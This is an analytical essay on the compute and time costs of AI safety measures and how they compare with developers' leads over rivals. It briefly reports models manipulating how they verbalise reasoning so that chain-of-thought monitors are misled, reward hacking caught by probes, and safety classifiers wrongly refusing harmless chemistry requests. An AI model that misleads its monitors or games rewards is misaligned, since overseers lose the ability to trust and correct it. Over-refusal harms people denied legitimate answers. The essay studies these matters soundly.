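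Small losses are also hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 75 percent of 200 questions correctly. Its score can easily change by 3 points between runs by chance, so a 3-point drop after safety training is weak evidence of a real loss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss of 1 point by the usual statistical standard, testers would need about 30,000 questions if chance affected the two runs independently. A developer that reports "no measurable loss" after a short test may therefore have missed a real one.

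### The cost of readable reasoning

Many safeguards for agents depend on people or other models being able to read the agent's chain of thought. In tests at OpenAI, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, but it takes more inference compute.

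A developer can also save compute by making a model's reasoning less readable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that reduces the computing power needed for each prompt but leaves part of the reasoning out of ordinary language. Tech Brew explains that the model loops its internal results back through itself instead of writing out each step, though Astra reportedly does this only to a limited degree. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow its reasoning compared with earlier models. Recurrent depth may not be the only cause.

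The cost of keeping reasoning readable is therefore the saving a developer gives up. If looping cut the compute for each request by 20 percent, a developer that refused to use it would pay 25 percent more than its rival for the same answer. That overhead would be larger than that of any classifier discussed above, but it would not appear in a safety budget, because the developer would be running its models the ordinary way.

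Readable reasoning may also be providing less safety over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's ability to rely on reading the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words. A developer could bear the full cost of keeping reasoning readable and still find that it misleads the monitors.

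### How to measure overhead

The right way to measure a safeguard's cost is to run the same model with and without it on the same tasks. The tasks should be a sample of real customer requests, because a test full of attacks will overstate the cost of a safeguard that acts mainly on suspicious requests, and a test without attacks will understate it. The published percentages are not all measured against the same quantity, so they should be converted to a common one before anyone uses them to rank safeguards.

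| Safeguard | Reported cost | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of Sharma and colleagues | 23.7% | Estimated cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Successor, according to Anthropic | about 1% | Cost of running Claude Opus 4 |
| Successor, according to Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5% | Cost of the older classifiers |
| Safety Reasoner at OpenAI | up to 16% | Total compute, safety reasoning included |
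| Monitoring at OpenAI | about 20% | The inference that OpenAI monitors |

Refusals can make a safeguard's overhead look smaller than it is. Suppose a developer receives 100 harmless requests that each take one unit of compute, and adds an input classifier that takes 24 units in total. The classifier wrongly refuses 44 of the requests before the model writes anything. The model now uses 56 units and the classifier 24, so total compute falls from 100 units to 80. But only 56 requests are answered, at an average of 1.43 units each, so the overhead per answered request is 43 percent.

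A fair measure divides the compute by the number of harmless requests that the model answers:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{C_1/N_1}{C_0/N_0} - 1$$

*C*₁ is the compute used with the safeguard, *N*₁ is the number of harmless requests answered with it, and *C*₀ and *N*₀ are the same quantities without it. For the 2025 classifiers, counting refusals of harmless requests raises the overhead from 23.7 to 24.2 percent. If the refusal rate were 1.74 percent and compute stayed the same, the overhead would be 25.9 percent. Refusals therefore add little to the overhead on average when they are rare.

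Refusals matter more to the people who receive them. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, on its own, flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. A company that sells models to chemists should measure refusals among chemists. The formula also leaves out customers who give up after a refusal, each of whom costs the developer more than the compute for one answer.

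The choice of baseline can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system uses 40 times less compute than "our baseline exchange classifier", the single classifier that reads requests and answers together. That baseline used about half again as much compute as the older pair of classifiers, so the reduction from the older pair is about 29 times. In the 2025 paper, 23.7 percent was the lowest overhead of the options tested, but the alternatives were classifiers that ran on the full-sized Sonnet model with long prompts. This shows that the researchers avoided a compute-heavy design, but a careful buyer would still want to know how much compute the system adds compared with using no classifier.

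### Why the cost fell, and what else could get cheaper

Most of the fall comes from simple arithmetic about rare events. If a cheap check reads everything and passes a fraction *f* on to an expensive one, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{cheap}} + f \times c_{\text{expensive}}$$

If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the small classifier cost a third of that and sent about 10 percent of conversations to the expensive one, for a total of about 0.43. A probe costs almost nothing, and Anthropic's sent on only 5.5 percent, so the total fell to about 0.055. This is about an eightfold reduction, which matches the measured figure. A newer classifier model and more efficient software cut the cost by another factor of three, and none of these savings required a new idea about what counts as harmful.

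So a safeguard can get much cheaper when the thing it looks for is rare and shows up in the model's internal activity. Google has taken a similar approach to misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that Google's probe refers about 8 percent of traffic to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and performs better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These figures seem inconsistent, since sending 8 percent of traffic to Flash should cost about 8 percent as much as sending all of it, not 2 percent. They may come from different tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) claims that probes can also efficiently catch reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task, in real time. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so an independent test would be stronger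 evidence.

Agents are harder to monitor with little compute, because suspicious behaviour can be spread over hours of work. According to *Exstill*, the hardest part for Google was going from short inputs to long ones. An investigator may also have to read far more than the few words that triggered the alarm. If the initial detectors used no compute, and investigators examined a tenth of an agent's work with twice the compute the agent had used on that tenth, the overhead would be 20 percent, the same as OpenAI's figure. Better detectors would reduce the overhead by raising fewer false alarms. Stricter ones would increase it, but a developer has reason to be strict because investigators never see anything the initial detectors miss.

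Filtering already adds little to the cost of a model. The performance lost to safety training is shrinking as methods improve, though less predictably than the cost of classifiers, because safety training changes the whole model and can't single out rare cases. But the sacrifice required to keep reasoning readable could well grow, since each new way of making models think without words adds to what a developer gives up by keeping the words.

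Developers also run more checks when checks become cheaper. Anthropic's classifier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Anthropic added similar checks for nine other kinds of misuse, and each flagged different conversations, an overhead of 1 percent would rise to about 10 percent.

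## Converting compute into months of delay

A developer that moves chips from capability research to safety falls behind, but its total compute keeps growing, so it eventually has as much compute for capability research as it had before the move. The number of months this takes is a first estimate of the delay.

Suppose the developer's compute doubles every *D* months, and safety work lowers the share that goes to capability research from *x*₀ to *x*. To get back to its old amount of research compute, the developer needs its total compute to grow by a factor of *x*₀/*x*. That takes log₂(*x*₀/*x*) doublings, so the delay in months is

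$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 \frac{x_0}{x}$$

An otherwise identical developer that made no cut has also grown by then, so the developer that made the cut stays this many months behind for as long as its share stays at *x*.

If a developer's compute doubles every six months and 50 percent of it initially goes to research, cutting that share to 45 percent delays the developer by 0.9 months, and cutting it to 40 percent delays it by 1.9 months. Cutting it to 25 percent causes a delay of exactly 6 months, because compute must double once to make up the difference. The delay depends only on the ratio of the shares, so it is the same for a developer with ten times the chips. A rival that skips safety and has 55 units of compute for research is about 25 days ahead of a careful developer that has 50.

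The same safety budget delays a developer less when capability research already gets most of the compute. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of a developer that spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers. If capability research got 68 of the remaining 73 percentage points and safety got 5, a rival that moved those 5 points into capability research would gain 19 days.

### How fast compute is doubling

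A six-month doubling time is close to what OpenAI has achieved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or a doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated these figures mainly from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed. Its range for the 2025 figure is about 1.25 to 2.2 million, which gives a doubling time of 5.4 to 6.7 months if the 2023 figure is right.

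The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. With *D* at nine, the three cuts cause delays of 1.4, 2.9 and 9 months. The nine-month doubling time covers newly sold chips rather than all chips in use, but if sales keep growing at that pace, the total will eventually do so too.

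Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which two developers hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent of the total. The article projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would grow their compute about fourfold in 2026, so six months is a reasonable doubling time for a decision made now, and nine is safer for a plan that runs to the end of the decade. When compute grows more slowly, spending the same share of it on safety causes a longer delay.

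The rule requires the doubling time of research compute, which can differ from that of total compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its total compute grew 4.5-fold between those years, so if research's share fell from 70 to 50 percent, research compute grew 3.2-fold, doubling about every seven months.

### From research compute to arrival dates

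The rule measures how far a developer trails in research compute. What matters to a competitor is when the developer's models reach a given capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a formula for this. The paper is mainly about the contest between developers for first place, but the formula applies to one developer by itself. Solved for the arrival date, it is:

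$$T(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\left[1 + \left(e^{\gamma T_0} - 1\right)\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\varepsilon}\right]$$

*T*₀ is how many months the developer would take at its usual research share *x*₀, and *T*(*x*) is how many it takes at the lower share *x*. The research elasticity ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it to one half, so quadrupling compute doubles research speed, and halving compute cuts research speed by 29 percent. The rate γ at which growing compute speeds up research equals ε times the growth rate of compute. If compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, research speed doubles every twelve months from compute growth alone, and γ is ln 2/12 per month.

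The formula follows from an assumption about the pace of progress. On Gan's path from automated coding (*F* = 0) to AI that outdoes the top experts (*F* = 1), capability rises at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where *K* is total compute and φ(*F*) is how productive research is when models of capability *F* help with it. Gan divides both sides by φ(*F*) and adds up over the whole path. The left side then depends only on the capability the developer has to reach, and the right side is the research it has done along the way. That total must be the same at either share, so Gan sets the two totals equal, which gives the formula.

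If the developer needs 18 months at full speed and cuts its compute share from 50 to 25 percent, the expression in square brackets is 1 + 1.828 × 1.414, or 3.586. Twelve times the base-2 logarithm of 3.586 is 22.1 months, so the developer arrives 4.1 months late. Cuts to 45 and 40 percent cause delays of 0.6 and 1.3 months. Near a 50 percent share, each percentage point cut adds a little over three days. If compute doubles every nine months instead of six, cuts to 45, 40 and 25 percent cause delays of 0.7, 1.5 and 4.9 months.

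These delays are smaller than those the rule gives because both developers start from the same point. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows when the rule is exact. If a developer does no capability research for a year while its compute quadruples, one eighth of its compute is then as much as one half was at the start. It can use that eighth to repeat the full-speed path step for step, reaching every milestone exactly twelve months late, as the rule predicts. If it had instead used one eighth of its compute from the first day, it would have done an extra year of research, though on less compute, and by the arrival formula it would finish 8.6 months late.

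Early research matters less as the path gets longer, so the delay approaches the rule's figure. Over a 36-month path, halving the share causes a 5.4-month delay. The rule therefore gives an upper limit on the delay from a cut that begins today, as long as compute keeps growing at the assumed rate.

### Turning overhead into months

Safeguards on customers' requests use compute that a less careful rival could spend on research. If customers take a share *c* of all compute and the safeguards add an overhead *o*, dropping the safeguards frees

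$$c \times \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Suppose serving customers takes 45 percent of compute, including safeguards that add 24 percent overhead, close to that of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. The safeguards then use 8.7 percentage points of the total (45 × 0.24/1.24). A rival that moved all 8.7 points into research would raise its research share from 50 to 58.7 percent, gaining 1.4 months by the rule and 0.9 by the arrival formula.

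Removing an overhead of 1 percent frees only 0.4 points of compute, or about two days by the rule. Classifiers that use less compute have therefore removed almost all of the delay that this safeguard could cause. The 1.4 months was a high estimate, because a developer with more customers than it can serve would probably sell some of the freed compute. If it sold half, it would gain about three weeks.

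Monitoring its own research agents slows a developer's research. If monitoring added 20 percent to all research compute, the delay would be 6 × log₂(1.2), or 1.6 months. But OpenAI's 20 percent applies only to the inference it monitors. If research gets 50 percent of a developer's compute, and monitored agents and their monitoring use a quarter of that, the monitoring uses 2.1 percent of total compute. A rival that did no monitoring would then be 11 days ahead.

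### How strongly research speed responds to compute

Gan assumed the elasticity of one half rather than measuring it. The delay depends considerably on this value, as the table shows for an 18-month path in which compute doubles every six months.

| Research share after the cut from 50% | Simple rule | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9 months | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
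| 40% | 1.9 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 6.0 months | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

At an elasticity of 1, halving the compute halves the speed. The expression in square brackets for the last row is then 1 + 7 × 2 = 15, and the developer finishes after 23.4 months.

Spending shares give an indirect estimate of the elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the standard economic result that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of its research effort to an input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Compute would then account for at most two thirds, so 1 percent more compute would add at most about 0.67 percent to research effort.

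Progress probably rises by less than effort does, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. Economists call this stepping on toes, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes it in a model of AI research. If doubling effort made progress only 1.7 times as fast, the elasticity of progress to compute would be about one half, matching Gan's figure. However, the 1.7 is an illustration, and the share of spending dates from before agents did much of the work.

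Replacing human researchers with agents should raise the elasticity, because agents need compute to come up with ideas as well as to run experiments. In a laboratory where agents did nearly everything, compute would make up almost the whole research budget, and a given safety share would delay the developer by more months than it does today.

### Whether ideas or chips are the limit

A single elasticity also does not show whether researchers can make up for missing compute. With fewer chips, they might choose their experiments better and lose little, or they might have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them.

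Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards it. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 if compute and researchers can replace each other fairly easily, and 0 if neither is any use without the other. Their first estimate was 2.58, which implies that companies short of chips could largely make do with more research labour.

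Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments near the frontier a company could afford instead of how much raw compute it had. They did this because testing a method for the newest models may require a model of nearly that size, and those models keep getting bigger. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate was −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

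Neither estimate deserves much trust. The data had only 27 observations, and the headcounts included staff who did no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI that year, with 90 percent of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training compute differently. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu concede that if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

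In the second version, safety work would delay a developer considerably more. If the compute needed per experiment grows as fast as total compute, a developer can't run more experiments next year than this year, and growing compute no longer helps it catch up. The path then lengthens in proportion to (*x*₀/*x*)^ε. At an elasticity of one half, cutting the share from 50 to 45 percent adds a month and halving it adds 7.5, the same as if the stock of compute never grew. At an elasticity of 1, halving the share adds 18 months. This is the only case here in which the simple rule, with *D* at six, understates the delay. Developers can reduce the delay by learning from small experiments, but only if they keep getting better at this as models grow.

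A developer whose progress is limited by ideas has more chips than its researchers have good uses for, so it could give some to safety with almost no delay. Probably no developer was in that position in 2026, when chips were scarce.

Developers could estimate the elasticity of research progress with respect to compute more cheaply than outsiders can. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of compute and labour. As a less expensive alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the compute and the same staff. The base-2 logarithm of the answer is the elasticity, so an answer of "1.4 times as fast" implies an elasticity of about one half.

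### Whether a small delay grows

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In Gan's model, research at the end of the path is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. Stronger self-improvement still doesn't lengthen the slower developer's delay for a path of a given length, because the productivity term φ does not appear in the arrival formula. A better model does better research, but the slower developer gets the same boost from each capability level when it reaches that level. If self-improvement shortens the path, the delay shrinks too. Halving the research share delays a developer by 2.7 months on a nine-month path, compared with 4.1 months on an 18-month path.

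But as progress accelerates, the same number of months represents a larger difference in capability. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second. When it finishes, a rival that cut its research share to 45 percent is only 0.6 months behind but has reached only 0.84 on the scale. A rival that cut its share to 25 percent has reached 0.44.

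The timing of a cut matters for a similar reason. By the same equations, a developer that stops all capability research for the first three months of the path finishes only 1.1 months late, because it has little compute then compared with later. If it stops for three months starting at month 15, it finishes 2.6 months late.

Self-improvement may not yet be strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that it would be if each one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual productivity gain per point at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, but stress that this is a rough estimate. The effect is also getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding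 agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Below the 15 percent threshold, progress still depends on growing compute, so the doubling time remains an important input to any estimate of delay.

A small delay is more likely to grow through its effect on revenue and investment, since better models bring in more of both, which pays for more chips. Both the rule and the formula assume that the two developers' compute grows at the same rate, which is no longer true if the lagging developer also loses customers. Suppose the leader's compute doubles every six months and the other's every six and a half. The leader's compute grows 16-fold in 24 months, while the other developer's takes 26 months. The second developer is then two months behind without any cut to its research share, and the gap widens by another month each year.

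### Large training runs

A developer can divide compute among thousands of experiments almost any way it likes, but it has less freedom with its biggest training run, which needs a large number of connected chips for weeks or months. If safety work takes a tenth of the chips from a three-month run, the run takes ten days longer. If the developer stops the run for three weeks to check something, the model is three weeks late, even if safety's share of that year's compute barely changes.

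Safety work often doesn't have to take compute from the final training run. If final runs took a tenth of research compute, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, they would use 5 points of a 50 percent share and experiments would use 45. A developer that cut the total to 40 percent and protected its final run would have to take all 10 points from experiments. By the rule, its experiments would then trail by 2.2 months, compared with 1.9 if it spread the cut evenly. The next model would arrive on time, but the one after it would have fewer improvements.

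New chips also arrive in large batches. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but individual sites grow in jumps. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Suppose a run needed four months on the smaller site and could not spread to new chips once it had begun. If it started in mid-January 2025, it would end in mid-May. If it started a month later on the larger site, it would take two months and end in mid-April, so a month of safety testing before the run would not have delayed its completion.

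A delay in preparing a model can also push back its arrival by more than the length of that delay. If safety work makes a developer miss its turn on the only site large enough for the final run, the model has to wait until the site is free again, which could take months. It is therefore better to estimate a model's arrival from the schedule of its final run, then add any part of the lag in experiments that the developer has to make up before the run can begin.

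## Comparing the delay with the lead, and asking whether a lead is decisive

A developer that loses one month to safety work stays in front if it leads its closest rival by three months, and falls behind if it leads by two weeks. The lead is hard to measure, though. The closest rival may be another American company, a Chinese one, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and each of them trails by a different amount.

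### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads are shortest among American companies. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the gap between them seldom exceeds a few months and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a sacrifice, so he had a reason to make leads sound short. But scores in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index fit his description. Google took first place in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI passed it in December, Google was ahead again on 19 February, and OpenAI overtook it two weeks later. The margins were a point or two, and each score's uncertainty range spans about ten points, so it is hard to be sure that anyone was ahead.

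Lists of released models can also hide a lead. Anthropic held its model Mythos back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic was months ahead in the spring and no public ranking showed it.

The gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer, is easier to measure because there are many models of both kinds. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap is the time since that date. This test is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculated its index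 many times on resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model simply to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months.

Epoch AI also starts counting the lag late. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no model beat it on the index until November. If an open-weight model matches GPT-5 exactly, the stricter version of the method counts its lag from November, which makes the lag more than three months shorter than if it were counted from GPT-5's release. This helps explain how a lag of four to six months can be consistent with an average gap of 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

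*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds a shorter lag using a different index and method. It measures the time since any closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. By that measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind when it was released in June 2026. But the lag grows every day until the next open-weight release, and Epoch AI averages over all the days between releases.

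The measured lag also depends on the test. In October 2026 the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on tests of hacking skill, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and in September the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but notes that outsiders often run open-weight models through services that make them perform worse. A four-month lag on public tests could therefore be a real lag of about seven months.

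Estimates of China's lag largely cover the same companies as estimates for open-weight models, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It adds two months because American developers often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are one analyst's judgement. An older report, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), put the lag at three to six months, but the methods behind the two estimates are too different to show that the lag has grown.

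| Who trails the leaders | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Other American companies | A few months at most | Amodei's judgement, and close scores on Epoch AI's index |
| Open-weight models, many public tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI's daily comparison, January to May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 on its release | 3.4 months | First closed model with the same score |
| Open-weight models, hacking tests | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
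| Chinese models | 7 months, or about 9 with unreleased models | Release dates, plus ChinaTalk's adjustment |

### Subtracting the delay

Three months is a generous estimate of a leading American company's lead over its closest domestic rival, and seven months is a reasonable estimate of its lead over Chinese companies. The next table subtracts from these leads the delays that the simple conversion rule gives when compute doubles every six months. It assumes that the rival spends nothing on safety and doesn't slow down.

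| What the careful developer does | Delay | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors its research agents | 0.4 months | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Cuts its research share from 50 to 45 percent | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Cuts it to 40 percent | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Cuts it to 25 percent | 6.0 | 3 months behind | 1.0 |

A developer that spent about the share on safety that Anthropic reports would keep most of its domestic lead and most of its lead over China. It would lose the domestic lead and nearly all of the lead over China if it halved its capability research.

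Unlike a steady safety budget, repeated pauses keep reducing a lead. A developer that keeps its research share at 45 percent stays 0.9 months behind where it would have been, no matter how long it does so. A developer that stops work for three weeks twice a year loses 1.4 months every year, so after two years it would have almost nothing left of a three-month lead. Each pause can look small enough to accept when the developer compares it with its original lead.

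A lead can also be treated as time for safety work, which may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the US to pause, negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail, going as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown in the US alone would be enough. They differ mainly on how hard it is to align a system more capable than people, so a better measurement of the lead wouldn't settle the disagreement.

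### Safety costs against a tenfold advantage in chips

The best-known case that safety costs are too small to matter is Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered the bills then before American legislators, which would mostly have required developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he put the cost to a large developer at $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that he expected GPT-6's training to cost.

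People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested an estimate of 1 percent of training costs instead. He added another 1 percent for the demands he expected next. He estimated that the US had ten times as much compute as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. He reckoned that after paying for safety, the US could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

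Under the conversion rule, a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of about 20 months, which is within Alexander's range, and losing 2 percent of that advantage shortens the lead by about five days. Alexander contrasted this loss with proposals to sell advanced American chips to China, which he said could cut the advantage to about two to one. That would shorten the lead by 14 months under the same rule. He pointed out that some of the people who most opposed safety rules because of China also supported the chip sales.

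The essayist Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought Alexander had measured the wrong thing. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, yet it slows the rest of the company by far more than that. He argued that safety rules would slow a laboratory in the same way, because people have to wait for each other's approval, and that such rules tend to accumulate. He also doubted that China would stay content to follow, since its government can redirect money quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity.

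Krishnan also argued that the answer depends on how AI develops. If AI systems start improving themselves and the race is close, every month matters. If the US keeps a durable advantage in compute, being six months slower might be fine. He listed five such uncertainties, including how hard alignment is and how quickly China catches up. Four possible values for each give 1,024 possible worlds, and he thought Alexander's argument worked only in some of them.

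By 2026 Alexander's estimate of the compute advantage looked about right or even too low. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Kyle Chan told a U.S. House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

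But this advantage has produced a lead of seven to nine months, less than the one to two years Alexander expected. The costs have also risen well above 2 percent, judging by Anthropic's safety research and OpenAI's monitoring. Waiting has caused an even larger delay, since Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, more than 20 times the five days that Alexander's figures imply.

This supports Krishnan's view that direct spending is a poor measure of the cost. However, developers chose much of the waiting themselves, whereas Krishnan was worried about compliance. Government limits have started to matter too. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), complained in June that each week of delay to a model's release shortens the few months in which its developer can earn back a large part of the training cost. If that period is four months, a one-month delay could cost the developer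 a quarter of the income, provided that competitors release their models on time.

Alexander's argument also compares countries, but each country's compute is divided among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google at about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. By these estimates, OpenAI would have five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek but less than Google. The American advantage could also shrink if China pooled its chips. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which a Chinese national project gathers 10 percent of the world's compute, which matches the high estimate for OpenAI. Alexander's reasoning therefore holds fairly well for an American developer worried about China in the next few years, but it is of little use to a developer worried about a careless American competitor with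 as many chips.

### Developers said to spend little on safety

People who worry about a careless competitor usually mean xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta or the Chinese companies. None of them is known to spend nothing on safety. Glass.ai included xAI in its count of safety staff. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up an Alignment & Preparedness team in 2026 and recruited researchers to study the risks of more capable systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A new team is weak evidence of a large budget, as OpenAI's Superalignment team showed.

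These companies' model scores give little reason to think that spending less on safety has put them ahead. In Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 when it came out in April 2026, slightly less than models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was level with OpenAI's three-month-old o3, and GPT-5 passed it a month later. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, which Google had beaten five months earlier.

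Skipping safety could still bring an advantage that doesn't show up in the index scores. These companies differ in chips, staff and experience, and any of these could outweigh the effect of a safety budget. The effect is also too small to detect. The best score on the index rises by roughly one point a month, so the 25 days that a rival gains by skipping a 5 percent safety budget amount to less than one point, and the scores are uncertain by several points.

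The pace of releases is no better a guide. NDTV reported that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and that the large American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12. Some of those were minor variants, and a company can release many models without getting any closer to the frontier.

### How a follower uses the leader's work

Chinese companies are closer behind the leaders than their chips would suggest, partly because of distillation. This means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the follower doesn't have to discover the solutions itself. The Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half, or 6.5 months. The 6.5-month estimate rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its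 own model R1.

ChinaTalk argues that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers can also save money in other ways. Leading developers pay high prices for new training data and for the simulated tasks on which they train their agents. Months later, the sellers often offer the same material to everyone for much less. Researchers also publish or discuss their methods, so a follower can skip experiments that failed.

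Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. ChinaTalk adds that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on coding by agents, and that Anthropic reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in September. Anthropic has an interest in these figures because it wants tighter controls on chip exports, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine. But Chhabra (2025) also told the US Senate that Chinese companies use distillation to make up for their lack of compute.

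Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, so that a copyist sees only the answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers recovered hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time before its changes and less than 1 percent afterwards. These defences work poorly for coding, because a coding agent's edits and commands often run on the customer's computer, where anyone can record them, and a copyist can check the resulting code by running it. Resellers in China also sell access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

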